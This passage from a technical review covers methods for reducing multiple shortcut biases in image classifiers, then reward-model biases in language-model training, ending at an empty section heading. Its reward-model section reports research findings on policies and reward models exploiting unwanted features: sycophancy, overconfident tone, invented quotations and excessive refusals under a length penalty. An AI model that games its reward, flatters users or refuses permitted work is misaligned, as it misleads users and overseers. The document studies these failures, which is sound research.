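Here Lᵢ is the loss of group i and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The gradient ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which changing the network would raise that loss fastest. The second term is zero when the weighted gradients cancel out. The network is then Pareto stationary, meaning that no small change would lower every group's loss to first order. The factor λ, which also changes during training, sets how much the second term counts.

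The first term shifts weight towards groups with low training loss because the network easily memorises the rarest group, which can then have the lowest training loss and the worst test accuracy. GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with high training loss, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment it gradually gave the rare groups less weight.

Most of the improvement came from the second term, however. With fixed equal weights, accuracy averaged over the groups was 79.2%. Using only the first term lowered it to 77.3%, using only the second raised it to 82.3%, and using both gave 82.9%.

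These figures come from MultiCelebA, a benchmark of celebrity photographs that Kim and colleagues built. The task is to recognise high cheekbones, which in the training data usually go with being female and young. Gender and age each match the label in 95.3% of the photographs, and neither does in 0.22%. All the methods in the table except standard training had labels for both cues. Upweighting gives rare groups more weight.

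| Method | Accuracy on data like training (%) | Neither misleads | Only age misleads | Only gender misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0 | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 |
| DFR | 85.5 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 |
| GroupDRO | 83.5 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Upweighting | 83.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | 84.3 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |

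Every method lowered accuracy on the photographs where only age was misleading, and even the best method lowered it by 4.1 points. Gender had been a correct cue on those photographs, and the networks could no longer rely on it as much. So having labels for all the treated shortcuts does not guarantee that every group benefits. Kim and colleagues' network scored between 82% and 85% in all four groups, which may be close to the limit of what it could learn about cheekbones from these photographs.

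Kim and colleagues also tested their method with a third cue, a slightly open mouth, that had no labels in training. Where all three cues were misleading, accuracy rose from 11.1% with standard training to 70.0% with their method, still well below the 82.6% on photographs selected only because gender and age were misleading. They do not list accuracy where only the mouth was misleading, which would show whether treating gender and age had made the mouth cue more harmful.

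### Adding the shortcut during training

BAdd, a method by Sarridis and colleagues, reduces the influence of the many pictures where a shortcut works. In standard training, the few counterexamples push the network away from the shortcut, but this raises the loss on the other pictures, which soon push it back.

To prevent this, BAdd first trains a separate network to predict the labelled cues. While the main network trains, BAdd adds the separate network's features, b, to the main network's features, h, just before the last layer, which computes its scores from h + b. Where the shortcuts work, b already leads to the right answer, so these pictures have little effect on the main network, which learns mostly from the counterexamples. After training, engineers drop b and refit the last layer on h alone.

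BAdd is closely related to the product of experts used for text. Its last layer is linear, so adding features adds scores, which multiplies the corresponding probabilities (apart from rescaling). The main difference is that in BAdd the two sets of features share a last layer.

Sharing the last layer's weights seems to matter. Sarridis and colleagues also tried concatenating the features instead of adding them, which lets the last layer weight them separately. On digits whose background colour matched the label 99.9% of the time, accuracy was 36.5% with concatenation and 91.7% with addition. The researchers suggest that the last layer can ignore b when it has separate weights for it, which would make the method equivalent to standard training.

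On UrbanCars, BAdd left gaps of 4.3 points when the background was misleading, 1.6 when the object was and 3.9 when both were, with 91.0% accuracy on data like the training data. It also improved gender prediction on unedited celebrity photographs, raising accuracy from 91.1% to 95.1% where lipstick was misleading and from 86.7% to 92.7% where heavy make-up was. Because both figures rose, there is no sign that BAdd replaced reliance on one cue with reliance on the other.

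Dwivedi and colleagues extend the idea by training a separate encoder for each cue and giving more weight to the encoders whose features most resemble the main network's. They then discard the encoders and fine-tune the main network with a penalty on sensitivity to the remaining cue directions. They say this enforces "provable invariance", but a penalty discourages reliance on the cues without ruling it out.

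### Which labels are needed?

Datasets often have many labels, not all of which describe shortcuts. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, use the example of detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. Camera quality affects the picture, so a network could use it as a shortcut. A patient's sugar intake may predict the disease, but it probably doesn't affect how the retina looks except through the disease, so it wouldn't give the network a shortcut.

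Zheng and Makar show that, under their assumptions about what causes what, it is enough to treat the attributes that directly affect the picture. They find them with two tests:

- Drop an attribute if it is unrelated to the label once the other attributes are known.
- Keep a remaining attribute only if the picture still contains information about it once the label and the other attributes are known.

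Such tests work poorly on whole images, so Zheng and Makar first train a network to predict the attributes from each image, then run the second test on its predictions.

Treating unnecessary attributes can give some pictures very large weights. The method reweights each picture by P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), where y is its label and v its combination of attribute values, and the denominator is small when y and v rarely occur together. Two two-valued attributes and a two-valued label give only eight combinations, while twelve such attributes and the label give 8,192, many of which will be rare or missing.

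Zheng and Makar tested this on bird photographs with 12 attributes. Two were real shortcuts, the background and small black patches that imitated camera artefacts. The other ten were related to the type of bird but did not affect the picture. Their method identified both shortcuts in all ten simulations. Running the tests on the raw pictures identified both in one simulation and only one of them in each of the other nine. When both shortcuts were reversed in the test data, the full method did better than versions that treated all 12 attributes.

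Alavi's model lets an engineer leave weak but real shortcuts untreated, whereas Zheng and Makar's method leaves out only attributes that don't need treatment. If their tests miss one of the two real shortcuts, as those on raw pictures usually did, that shortcut would go untreated, which could cause the whac-a-mole effect. Their method also cannot help with a shortcut that has no label.

Removing information about each chosen cue separately may not be enough, as *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose young men, old men, young women and old women are equally common, and a network has a feature that is active only for young men and old women. The feature reveals neither gender nor age, because both are evenly split whether the feature is active or not, but it rules out two of the four combinations. The paper therefore makes the network's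 features independent of the combined groups, which again requires enough examples of each combination.

### How the methods compare

The next table shows accuracy on UrbanCars rather than gaps, so that lower ordinary accuracy cannot make a method look better.

| Method | Data like training (%) | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
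| DI, both labels | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | 91.8 | not listed | not listed | 87.6 |
| BAdd | 91.0 | 86.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

BAdd has a smaller gap than Last Layer Ensemble where both cues mislead, but Last Layer Ensemble classifies more of those pictures correctly. DI, a much simpler method, does about as well on those pictures as BAdd and the method from Kim and colleagues, though neither paper included DI in its UrbanCars comparison. Each of the last three columns is based on at most a few hundred test pictures, and the training set-ups differ, so differences of two or three points mean little.

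*VB-Mitigator* is a fairer comparison in some respects. Sarridis and colleagues trained 12 methods on UrbanCars with the same network and training schedule, using five random seeds and the settings recommended in each method's original paper. DI had the highest worst-group accuracy, at 86.1%, followed by BAdd at 84.6%. MAVias, which uses other models to suggest possible shortcuts and so needs no labels for them, scored 80.8%, and JTT scored 72.5%. The researchers who built the toolkit also developed BAdd and MAVias, but not DI. The comparison does not include Last Layer Ensemble or Kim and colleagues' method.

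A method's results with one shortcut were a poor predictor of its results with two. EnD, which uses shortcut labels to make a network's features less dependent on the shortcut, had a worst-group accuracy of 94.7% on Waterbirds but only 47.5% on UrbanCars. DI was eighth of the 12 methods on Waterbirds.

In Sarridis and colleagues' tests, GroupDRO came last on UrbanCars, with a worst-group accuracy of 20.0% and a standard deviation of 14.2 points. They attribute this to the dataset's two shortcuts, but GroupDRO also did badly in their tests with one shortcut, scoring 66.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.9% in Kim and colleagues' table. Li and colleagues' GroupDRO model was 75.2% accurate on UrbanCars images where both cues were misleading. So the training settings are a more likely explanation than the number of shortcuts.

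*BiasEdit* (2026), which detects and edits biased cues in pictures, suggests that editing can preserve ordinary accuracy on real photographs too. It is unrelated to the language-model method of the same name. It raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 63.4% on celebrity photographs in which both gender and age predicted smiling, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 96.5%. LfF reached only 51.1% on the worst group, and its ordinary accuracy fell to 62.2%. As with the *VB-Mitigator* results, though, worst-group accuracy may not reflect losses in other groups.

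## Finding shortcuts one after another and keeping the earlier fixes

Most methods that mitigate several shortcuts at once start with a list of those shortcuts. The training data alone cannot show which cues are shortcuts, so every method for handling unknown shortcuts relies on outside knowledge and can fail where that knowledge is wrong.

Alavi's PEEL relies on edits that are supposed to leave the right answer unchanged. In *MAVias*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) use a language model to identify which parts of a picture are irrelevant to its label. MiMu, by Zhao and colleagues, assumes that networks relying on shortcuts are overconfident and concentrate on too few parts of the input.

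### The PEEL loop

PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn) starts with a standard network, a list of candidate edits such as swapping the background or removing a watermark, and an empty bank of accepted edits. It then repeats these steps:

1. Apply each kind of edit that isn't yet in the bank to held-out pictures. An automatic validator rejects edited pictures in which the object itself seems to have changed.
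2. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the network's score on average. Keep those that change it significantly more than irrelevant edits do, such as mirroring or cropping the picture.
3. Audit 50 edited pictures of each remaining kind. Drop the kind if its true rate of bad edits could plausibly exceed 15%, which in practice allows three bad edits in 50.
4. Add the remaining kinds to the bank, and retrain the network with edits from the whole bank.
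5. Stop when a round adds nothing new.

A person could do the audit, but in Alavi's experiments every audit was automatic. Each audit used the known composition of the pictures where possible, and a second model otherwise.

Step 4 uses the whole bank, so earlier fixes still apply when later ones are added. The loop can discover shortcuts one at a time, but the final network is trained against all of them jointly, as in Last Layer Ensemble.

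On UrbanCars, the first round found both the background and object shortcuts, and the second found nothing more. One run on the bird photographs with watermarks needed two rounds. The first found only the background and raised worst-group accuracy to 93.5%, and the second added the watermark and raised it to 98.1%.

### Measuring scores instead of changed answers

A simpler version of step 2 would count how often an edit changes the network's answer. This can miss a shortcut when another shortcut supports the same answer. Suppose the core feature has a salience of 1 and each of two shortcuts has a salience of 0.8. When all three match the label, the total is 2.6. Reversing one shortcut lowers the total to 1, so the answer stays the same and the count misses the shortcut. But if both shortcuts mislead, the total is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the answer is wrong. Measuring the change in score would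 detect either shortcut, because reversing one changes the total by 1.6.

Alavi compared the two tests on the cat and dog pictures with eight added shortcuts. In the first round, randomising any one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the answers. The loop that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs and only one in another. The loop that used scores found all eight in every run, within three rounds. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 71.2%, about the same as the 68.6% from covering all eight from the start.

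### Results with exact and generated edits

A person can write the candidate list, but Alavi also tested a version in which other models write it using the network's mistakes. It compares the training pictures that the network classifies most confidently with held-out pictures that the network gets wrong or almost wrong. One model captions both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, for example that animals are more common among the city cars that the network gets wrong or almost wrong. The loop then tests each hypothesis by editing pictures.

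The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut.

| Method | Extra information | UrbanCars | Birds with watermarks | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 20.0 | 66.5 | 74.1 | 44.8 |
| PEEL | Exact edits, listed by hand | 94.1 | 98.2 | 94.0 | no exact edits |
| Mistake-driven PEEL | Exact edits, chosen by a language model | 94.1 | 98.0 | 93.5 | no exact edits |
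| Mistake-driven PEEL | Generated edits | 72.0 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 42.8 |
| ShortcutProbe | Class labels for validation pictures | 88.5 | not run | 85.6 | 82.4 |
| GroupDRO | Shortcut labels | 80.5 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 87.6 |
| DFR | Shortcut labels for validation pictures | 86.9 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 89.9 |

With exact edits, PEEL also avoided the whac-a-mole effect on UrbanCars. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 97.3%, and the gaps were 0.5 points for the background and 2.1 for the object. When both were misleading, the network was slightly more accurate than on ordinary pictures.

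However, the exact edits are the operations used to build the benchmarks. The language model had only three to choose from (swapping the background, swapping the object and toggling the watermark), so these results show that it can select the right edit but don't test whether it can invent one. The balanced UrbanCars validation pictures, which ShortcutProbe also uses, made the shortcuts easier to discover too, because about three quarters of the difficult pictures had a misleading background. The loop can work without such pictures, though. It found both shortcuts in all five runs on the birds with watermarks, where the network made only about six validation mistakes per class.

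The results also depended on which irrelevant edits were used for comparison. The mistake-driven version first used slight changes in brightness and blur. But it tests pictures with unusually high or low scores, and almost any large edit moves those scores towards the average. As a result, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, passed the test. When Alavi also required real edits to beat a placebo, no placebos passed, and the test still confirmed the same shortcuts. Alavi added this requirement after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

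An image model made the generated edits, mostly by repainting the area around the object. It damaged the object in at most 0.3% of the edited training pictures, but it often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14–43% of the accepted test edits changed the type of background, although some, such as adding a sailboat, were not meant to. Each of the three image editors that Alavi tried successfully added or removed a watermark in at most 9% of attempts.

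On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% over three runs. In the weakest run, the background gap was still 12.1 points, while the object gap was 2.8 points, probably because repainting the background also painted over the object. Alavi ran only one round with generated edits, so the experiment did not test whether later rounds would have helped.

On CelebA, the audit rejected every hypothesis in two of three runs, so the loop returned the standard network. The third run kept two hypotheses, about beards and sports stadiums, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%. Generated edits worked better on the dog pictures in Spawrious, for which no exact edits exist, raising worst-group accuracy from 55.1% to 73.2% on one split and from 34.1% to 46.5% on a harder one.

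### Edits that change the core feature

If an edit replaces a landbird with a waterbird but keeps the label "landbird", training on that picture teaches the network that birds are an unreliable cue. Step 2 cannot screen out such edits, because a network that uses the bird will respond when the bird changes. In Alavi's tests, swapping the bird passed step 2 along with the two real shortcuts, but the audit rejected it because all 50 sampled edits were bad. Without the audit, these swaps entered the bank, and worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

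How many bad edits a network can tolerate depends on which shortcuts remain uncovered. In the linear model with equally common labels, all groups stay correct as long as the share of bad edits is below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

Here p is the share of examples in which the core feature matches the label before any bad edits, R is the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). If the bird always matches the label and the only uncovered shortcut is a watermark that matches it 90% of the time, then σ(R) is 0.9 and the limit is 10%. Covering the watermark as well raises the limit to 50%.

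Alavi tested this on the bird photographs by covering only the background and swapping the bird in 5% of the edits. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, although 5% is below the predicted limit. Only 21% of the birds are waterbirds, which biases the classifier towards "landbird", and the formula did not account for this.

With 5% bad edits, the bird has a salience of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, the watermark has 2.20, and the imbalance subtracts another 1.32 for waterbirds. A waterbird with a misleading watermark has a margin of 2.94 − 2.20 − 1.32 = −0.58, so the model gets it wrong. Accounting for the imbalance lowers the limit on bad edits to about 3% with only the background covered and 21% with both shortcuts covered. These corrected limits match where accuracy dropped, but Alavi derived them after seeing the failure.

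Trying to fit every training example makes bad edits more harmful. In the same test, a network trained this way reached only 47.2% accuracy on the worst group. The harm is even more extreme in the linear model when an uncovered shortcut matches the label in every training example. A bad edit is then identical to a picture from the worst group with the wrong label, so a classifier that fits it must get that group wrong. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

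Automating the search for edits can make the problem worse. Alavi trained an adversarial network to make edits that changed the classifier's predictions as much as possible, and used CLIP to validate them. On the cat and dog pictures, the network learned to paint over the animals with stripes and a green texture. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that altered the animal, and in the watermark experiment it accepted 92% of those that altered the bird. Worst-group accuracy never rose by more than the normal variation between runs.

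### MAVias: treating everything irrelevant

MAVias lists possible shortcuts without checking which ones the network uses. An image-tagging model describes each training picture with tags from a vocabulary of 4,585. GPT-4o then picks out the tags that describe the class itself, and MAVias treats the rest as possible shortcuts. For a picture of a dog, these might include "couch", "pillow" and "red".

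CLIP turns each picture's irrelevant tags into a single list of numbers. During training, a small extra layer converts this list into class scores, which MAVias adds to the main network's scores, much as BAdd adds features. MAVias removes the extra layer after training.

On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues report 92.8% accuracy on data like the training data. Accuracy falls by 4.1 points to 88.7% where only the background misleads, by 2.4 points to 90.4% where only the object does, and by 6.7 points to 86.1% where both do. These three accuracies are all higher than Li and colleagues' results for standard training, so there is no sign of one shortcut replacing the other.

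The method depends on how accurately the language model identifies relevant tags. Sarridis and colleagues checked GPT-4o's choices by hand. On UrbanCars, 89.2% of the tags it labelled relevant were correct, but it identified only 71.7% of all the relevant tags. The method treated the missed tags as irrelevant, so training discouraged the network from using some core features. For ImageNet's class of carnivores, for example, the most common "irrelevant" tags include "fur".

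A shortcut without a suitable tag may also go untreated. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.7% with the full tag vocabulary and 91.1% with 30% of it, but only 79.4% with 20%. Sarridis and colleagues say the method's main requirement is a broad tag vocabulary and a suitable language model. They also warn against using cloud-based models for sensitive pictures, such as medical images.

*Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents another method that treats combinations of cues. The method counts how often each combination of objects and scenes appears with each class, then generates pictures of the rarer combinations. On UrbanCars, this raised accuracy from 40.5% to 52.9% on data unlike the training data. The method needs an existing, reliable list of what each picture contains, so it can only balance cues that someone has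 annotated.

### MiMu: spreading attention

MiMu does not need edits or a list of shortcuts. It works on transformers, which divide text into tokens or a picture into patches and assign an attention weight to each. Zhao and colleagues first train a source network with an extra penalty that discourages confident mistakes. They then train a second network of the same design to copy the source network's outputs while hiding a random 10–20% of the attention positions. A further penalty keeps the second network's attention on the remaining positions close to the source network's.

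On ImageNet-9 with added watermarks, MiMu raised accuracy from 77.1% to 80.2% with random backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with random watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Reliance on both shortcuts seems to have fallen, but much of it probably remains.

The language results were less even. On HANS, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 70.7%. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a network could identify duplicate questions among pairs that share most of their words. The network became less likely to answer "duplicate", so its accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on pairs that were not duplicates but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on pairs that were.

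Zhao and colleagues say that MiMu can reduce the influence of shortcuts but not eliminate it. They also consider it less effective against several shortcuts than against one, possibly because a single token or patch can contain more than one shortcut. Consistent with this, accuracy was lowest when both the background and the watermark were random, but MiMu's gain in that case, 4.5 points, was larger than its gain for backgrounds alone. The number of hidden positions also needs tuning, because hiding too few leaves strong shortcuts in place and hiding too many removes the core feature.

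### When a sequence of fixes converges

A loop like PEEL always stops, because each round has to add something from a finite list, but the network may still rely on shortcuts missing from that list. When Alavi gave PEEL edits for only four of the eight shortcuts on the cat and dog pictures, it stopped with 99.1% accuracy on data like the training data. But on pictures where only the other four shortcuts were misleading, the network did about as badly as when Alavi had covered the first four directly. The list must cover enough shortcuts for the core feature to outweigh the rest, which is more realistic when only a few shortcuts are strong.

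Earlier fixes also have to stay in place. In the earlier linear example with a car, a background and an object, the lowest margin is about −0.75 whether an engineer covers only the background or only the object. Alternating between the two fixes would never solve the problem, but keeping both raises the lowest margin to 2.20.

In a text experiment by Alavi, training on the first kind of rewrite lowered accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 56.6%, and accuracy then rose to 62.3% as the number of kinds reached six. The later gain may have come from longer training rather than from the fixes adding up, because a single kind of adversarial rewriting reached the same accuracy with as many training steps.

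Bad edits are most dangerous in the early rounds, because the core feature still competes with many shortcuts that have not yet been fixed. Engineers should therefore check the first edits at least as strictly as the later ones.

Finally, the network has to be able to learn the core feature. Alavi tested a version of PEEL that saves compute by retraining only the last layer. On the cat and dog pictures, it reached 19.0% on the worst group, compared with 71.3% when the whole network was retrained. The original network had learned from pictures in which the shortcuts were more reliable than the animals, and its earlier layers did not represent the animals well. On the bird photographs with watermarks, the network had already learned from ImageNet, and retraining only the last layer reached 95.7%.

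## Reward models: correcting one bias at a time

Reward models learn shortcuts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. The reward model scores each answer, and the probability that answer A is preferred to answer B is σ(a − b), where a and b are their scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A scores two points higher than B, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

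The recorded choices don't include reasons, so a reward model can learn to favor length when the winning answers tend to be longer. *Selective Tie Learning* lists wordiness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the features that can predict people's choices without reflecting quality. According to Lamparth and colleagues, reward models also treat a confident tone as a sign of quality and give lower scores to correct answers that hedge.

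These features also tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side anyway were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Rewarding shorter answers might therefore increase flattery. When the models only had to give a yes-or-no verdict, siding with the poster was not reliably linked to length.

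### The answers change with the reward

Because a policy writes its own answers, changing the reward also changes the answers. A standard form of this training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of answer y to some prompt, and r(y) is the answer's score, the ideal result is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally probable and one scores two points higher. With β = 1, it ends up about 7.4 times as probable as the other, and with β = 2, about 2.7 times.

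The correction that Lamparth and colleagues analyse replaces r with

r′(y) = r(y) − gφ(y).

Here φ(y) is the unwanted feature, such as length, and g is its coefficient in a regression of the scores on several features. The developer estimates g on a fixed set of answers, the audit data. The correction is exact only on those data, and the trained policy may produce quite different answers.

The paper's taxonomy therefore compares a policy trained on r with one trained on r′, based on whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed.

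| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in either direction counts, so a correction that lowered both quality and flattery would count as harmful substitution in the table. The labels describe combinations of results and don't identify a cause. The outcome can also depend on the audit data. For instance, a length correction based on human judgements may have a different effect from one based on a language model's.

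### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from the audit data alone can separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Let R be true quality, Φ the list of measured features, and D the joint distribution of (r, r′, R, Φ) on the audit data. There are four starting policies with the same D, and therefore the same value for every score B(D), but the correction leads to a different one of these outcomes for each policy. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates and any combination of them, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

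The proof uses a simple example where answers have three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, but the original reward is the sum of all three. The features are unrelated in the audit data. The correction removes length and leaves confidence plus quality.

However, the features may be correlated in the starting policy's answers. Each feature has a bell-shaped distribution with a variance of 1. Rewarding length then raises average length by 1/β and shifts the average of every other feature by its correlation with length, divided by β. Removing the reward for length undoes these shifts. The four cases below use β = 1.

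| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data contain no trace of these correlations, because they belong to the starting policy.

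In the third case confidence falls, whereas "substitution" suggests it would rise. But the proof also holds if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5. Removing the reward for length then raises confidence by 0.5 and still lowers quality by 0.1.

In this example, the reward for confidence is one point per unit both before and after the correction, and confidence changes only because it is correlated with length. The example therefore doesn't fit Lamparth and colleagues' description of substitution as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another.

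Pressure could move in a more literal sense if developers trained every policy until it was a fixed distance from the starting policy. With three uncorrelated features, removing the reward for length would then shift the other two, quality and confidence, about 22% further each. The remaining weights in Alavi's max-margin model all grow together in a similar way.

The theorem also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do come from that policy and β is known, an evaluator can weight each answer in proportion to e^(r′/β) to estimate what the trained policy would do. Lamparth and colleagues note that this estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

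Ordinary benchmarks are still useful despite the theorem, because accuracy on them partly predicts how well a reward model will work. The paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models of varying quality. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the models worked for choosing the best of several answers, and 0.61 with how well they worked for reinforcement learning.

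Ranking accuracy also misses changes in the scale of the scores, which can affect training even when the starting policy is the same. Doubling every score leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. A correction often changes the spread of the scores, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after.

A companion theorem gives measurements that are sufficient. If π is the policy trained on r and π′ the one trained on r′, an evaluator needs

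ΔJ = E_π′[R] − E_π[R]

and, for every other unwanted feature φⱼ,

Δⱼ = E_π′[φⱼ] − E_π[φⱼ],

where E denotes an average over a policy's answers. The sign of ΔJ gives the row of the outcome table, and whether any Δⱼ differs from zero gives the column. The proof is short because these two quantities define the outcomes in the first place.

The theorem is therefore most useful as a guide to what to measure. The evaluator still needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of unwanted features, and must allow for sampling error. Without a complete list, a good result shows only that none of the measured features changed.

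### The length-penalty experiment

In their length-penalty experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family. They subtracted λ points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) it contained, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. For each value of λ, they ran training four times for 600 steps, changing only the random seed. The Llama model wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens to each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable.

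The researchers then measured the length of the policy's answers to new prompts and ran three other tests. For 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, the policy gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. The policy also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The sycophancy test measured how often the policy abandoned a correct answer after the user asked whether it was sure.

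| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

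The fourth row is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the strongest penalty, the changes in length, confidence, TriviaQA accuracy and this probability were statistically significant, but those in MMLU and sycophancy were not.

This is harmful substitution by the taxonomy's definition. The penalty may have made the policy more confident, because the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, or it may have made the policy worse at answering questions by training it to write short answers.

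The size of the changes suggests that the penalty lowered accuracy directly. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of this 19-point increase, and higher confidence for only 4. If training had merely taught the policy to score higher by sounding more confident, that would not have made more of its answers wrong.

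The stable MMLU score doesn't rule out direct harm from the penalty either, because an MMLU answer is a single letter and can't be shortened. But the trivia format also leaves fairly little room for explanation, so if brevity caused the damage, it may have done so by changing how the policy answers in general rather than by cutting off its reasoning.

Some evidence supports a shift towards confidence. Hedging takes up words, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty adds to the incentive to drop hedges. The Skywork reward model also has many other exploitable features. In an audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, which didn't cover confidence, it gave higher scores to responses with 10 of 17 tested features that a stronger language model judged undesirable, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials.

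The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether their reward model favours the kind of confidence they measured. They trained the policy on general chat prompts but measured confidence as the probability it stated for a trivia answer, and a confident tone in chat doesn't necessarily lead to higher stated probabilities. They also didn't check whether the penalty made the policy decline to answer more often. A single language model judged all the trivia answers. The accuracy loss also varied a good deal between runs, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52 at the strongest penalty.

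In an earlier experiment, which the paper also cites, Miao and colleagues used the same kind of length penalty with three other policies and a different reward model. The remaining problem was excessive refusals, which are closer to overcaution than to overconfidence. So if length penalties do shift policies towards other features, the direction probably depends on the models. Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and did not compare them with a policy trained without the penalty.

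A control would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could train the same policy with the length penalty but otherwise give every answer the same reward. If trivia accuracy fell and confidence rose by similar amounts, the reward model's preferences would not be needed to explain the result. If confidence rose only when the reward model was used, the case for substitution would be much stronger.

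### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing length corrections on five reward models. They used best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This changes the answers users see without further training.

To correct for length, Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve of score against length over a whole collection of answers and subtract it from the scores. Fein and colleagues instead compare the reward model's internal features for long and short answers to the same prompt, and remove the direction in which they differ.

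The curve correction almost eliminated length bias by the usual measure, the correlation between score and length over all answers. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general chat ability, the average size of this correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But the correlation often remained or changed sign among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-N compares. In the table, a win rate above 50% means that the corrected reward model chose better answers than the original, after adjusting for length.

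| Reward model | Original correlation within prompts | Correlation after curve | Win rate after curve (%) | Correlation after direction removal | Win rate after direction removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4 | 0.005 | 54.4 |
| RewardBench 2 Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7 | −0.011 | 46.2 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1 | 0.087 | 51.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2 | 0.032 | 51.7 |
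| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2 | 0.041 | 51.8 |

Suppose a reward model's scores rise by 1 point per 100 words across a collection of answers, mostly because some prompts call for longer answers and also get higher scores. Among answers to the same prompt, scores rise by only 0.2 points per 100 words. Subtracting 1 point per 100 words removes the overall trend, but longer answers to the same prompt now score 0.8 points lower for each extra 100 words.

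On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the curve had the opposite effect. All four newer reward models ended up favouring longer answers, and this bias was stronger than their original bias toward either long or short ones. With the RewardBench 2 model, accuracy on the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Removing a direction worked better, bringing the within-prompt correlation between score and length closer to zero on AlpacaEval for all five reward models and improving the win rate for four. The exception was the RewardBench 2 model, which originally favoured shorter answers slightly. Its scores became almost independent of length, but the answers it chose got worse.

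These failures are good evidence that a correction can pass its own test and still make answers worse. The re-test didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other untreated feature, so the failures aren't evidence that one bias replaced another. Overcorrection could equally explain the worse answers.

### What thirty papers measured

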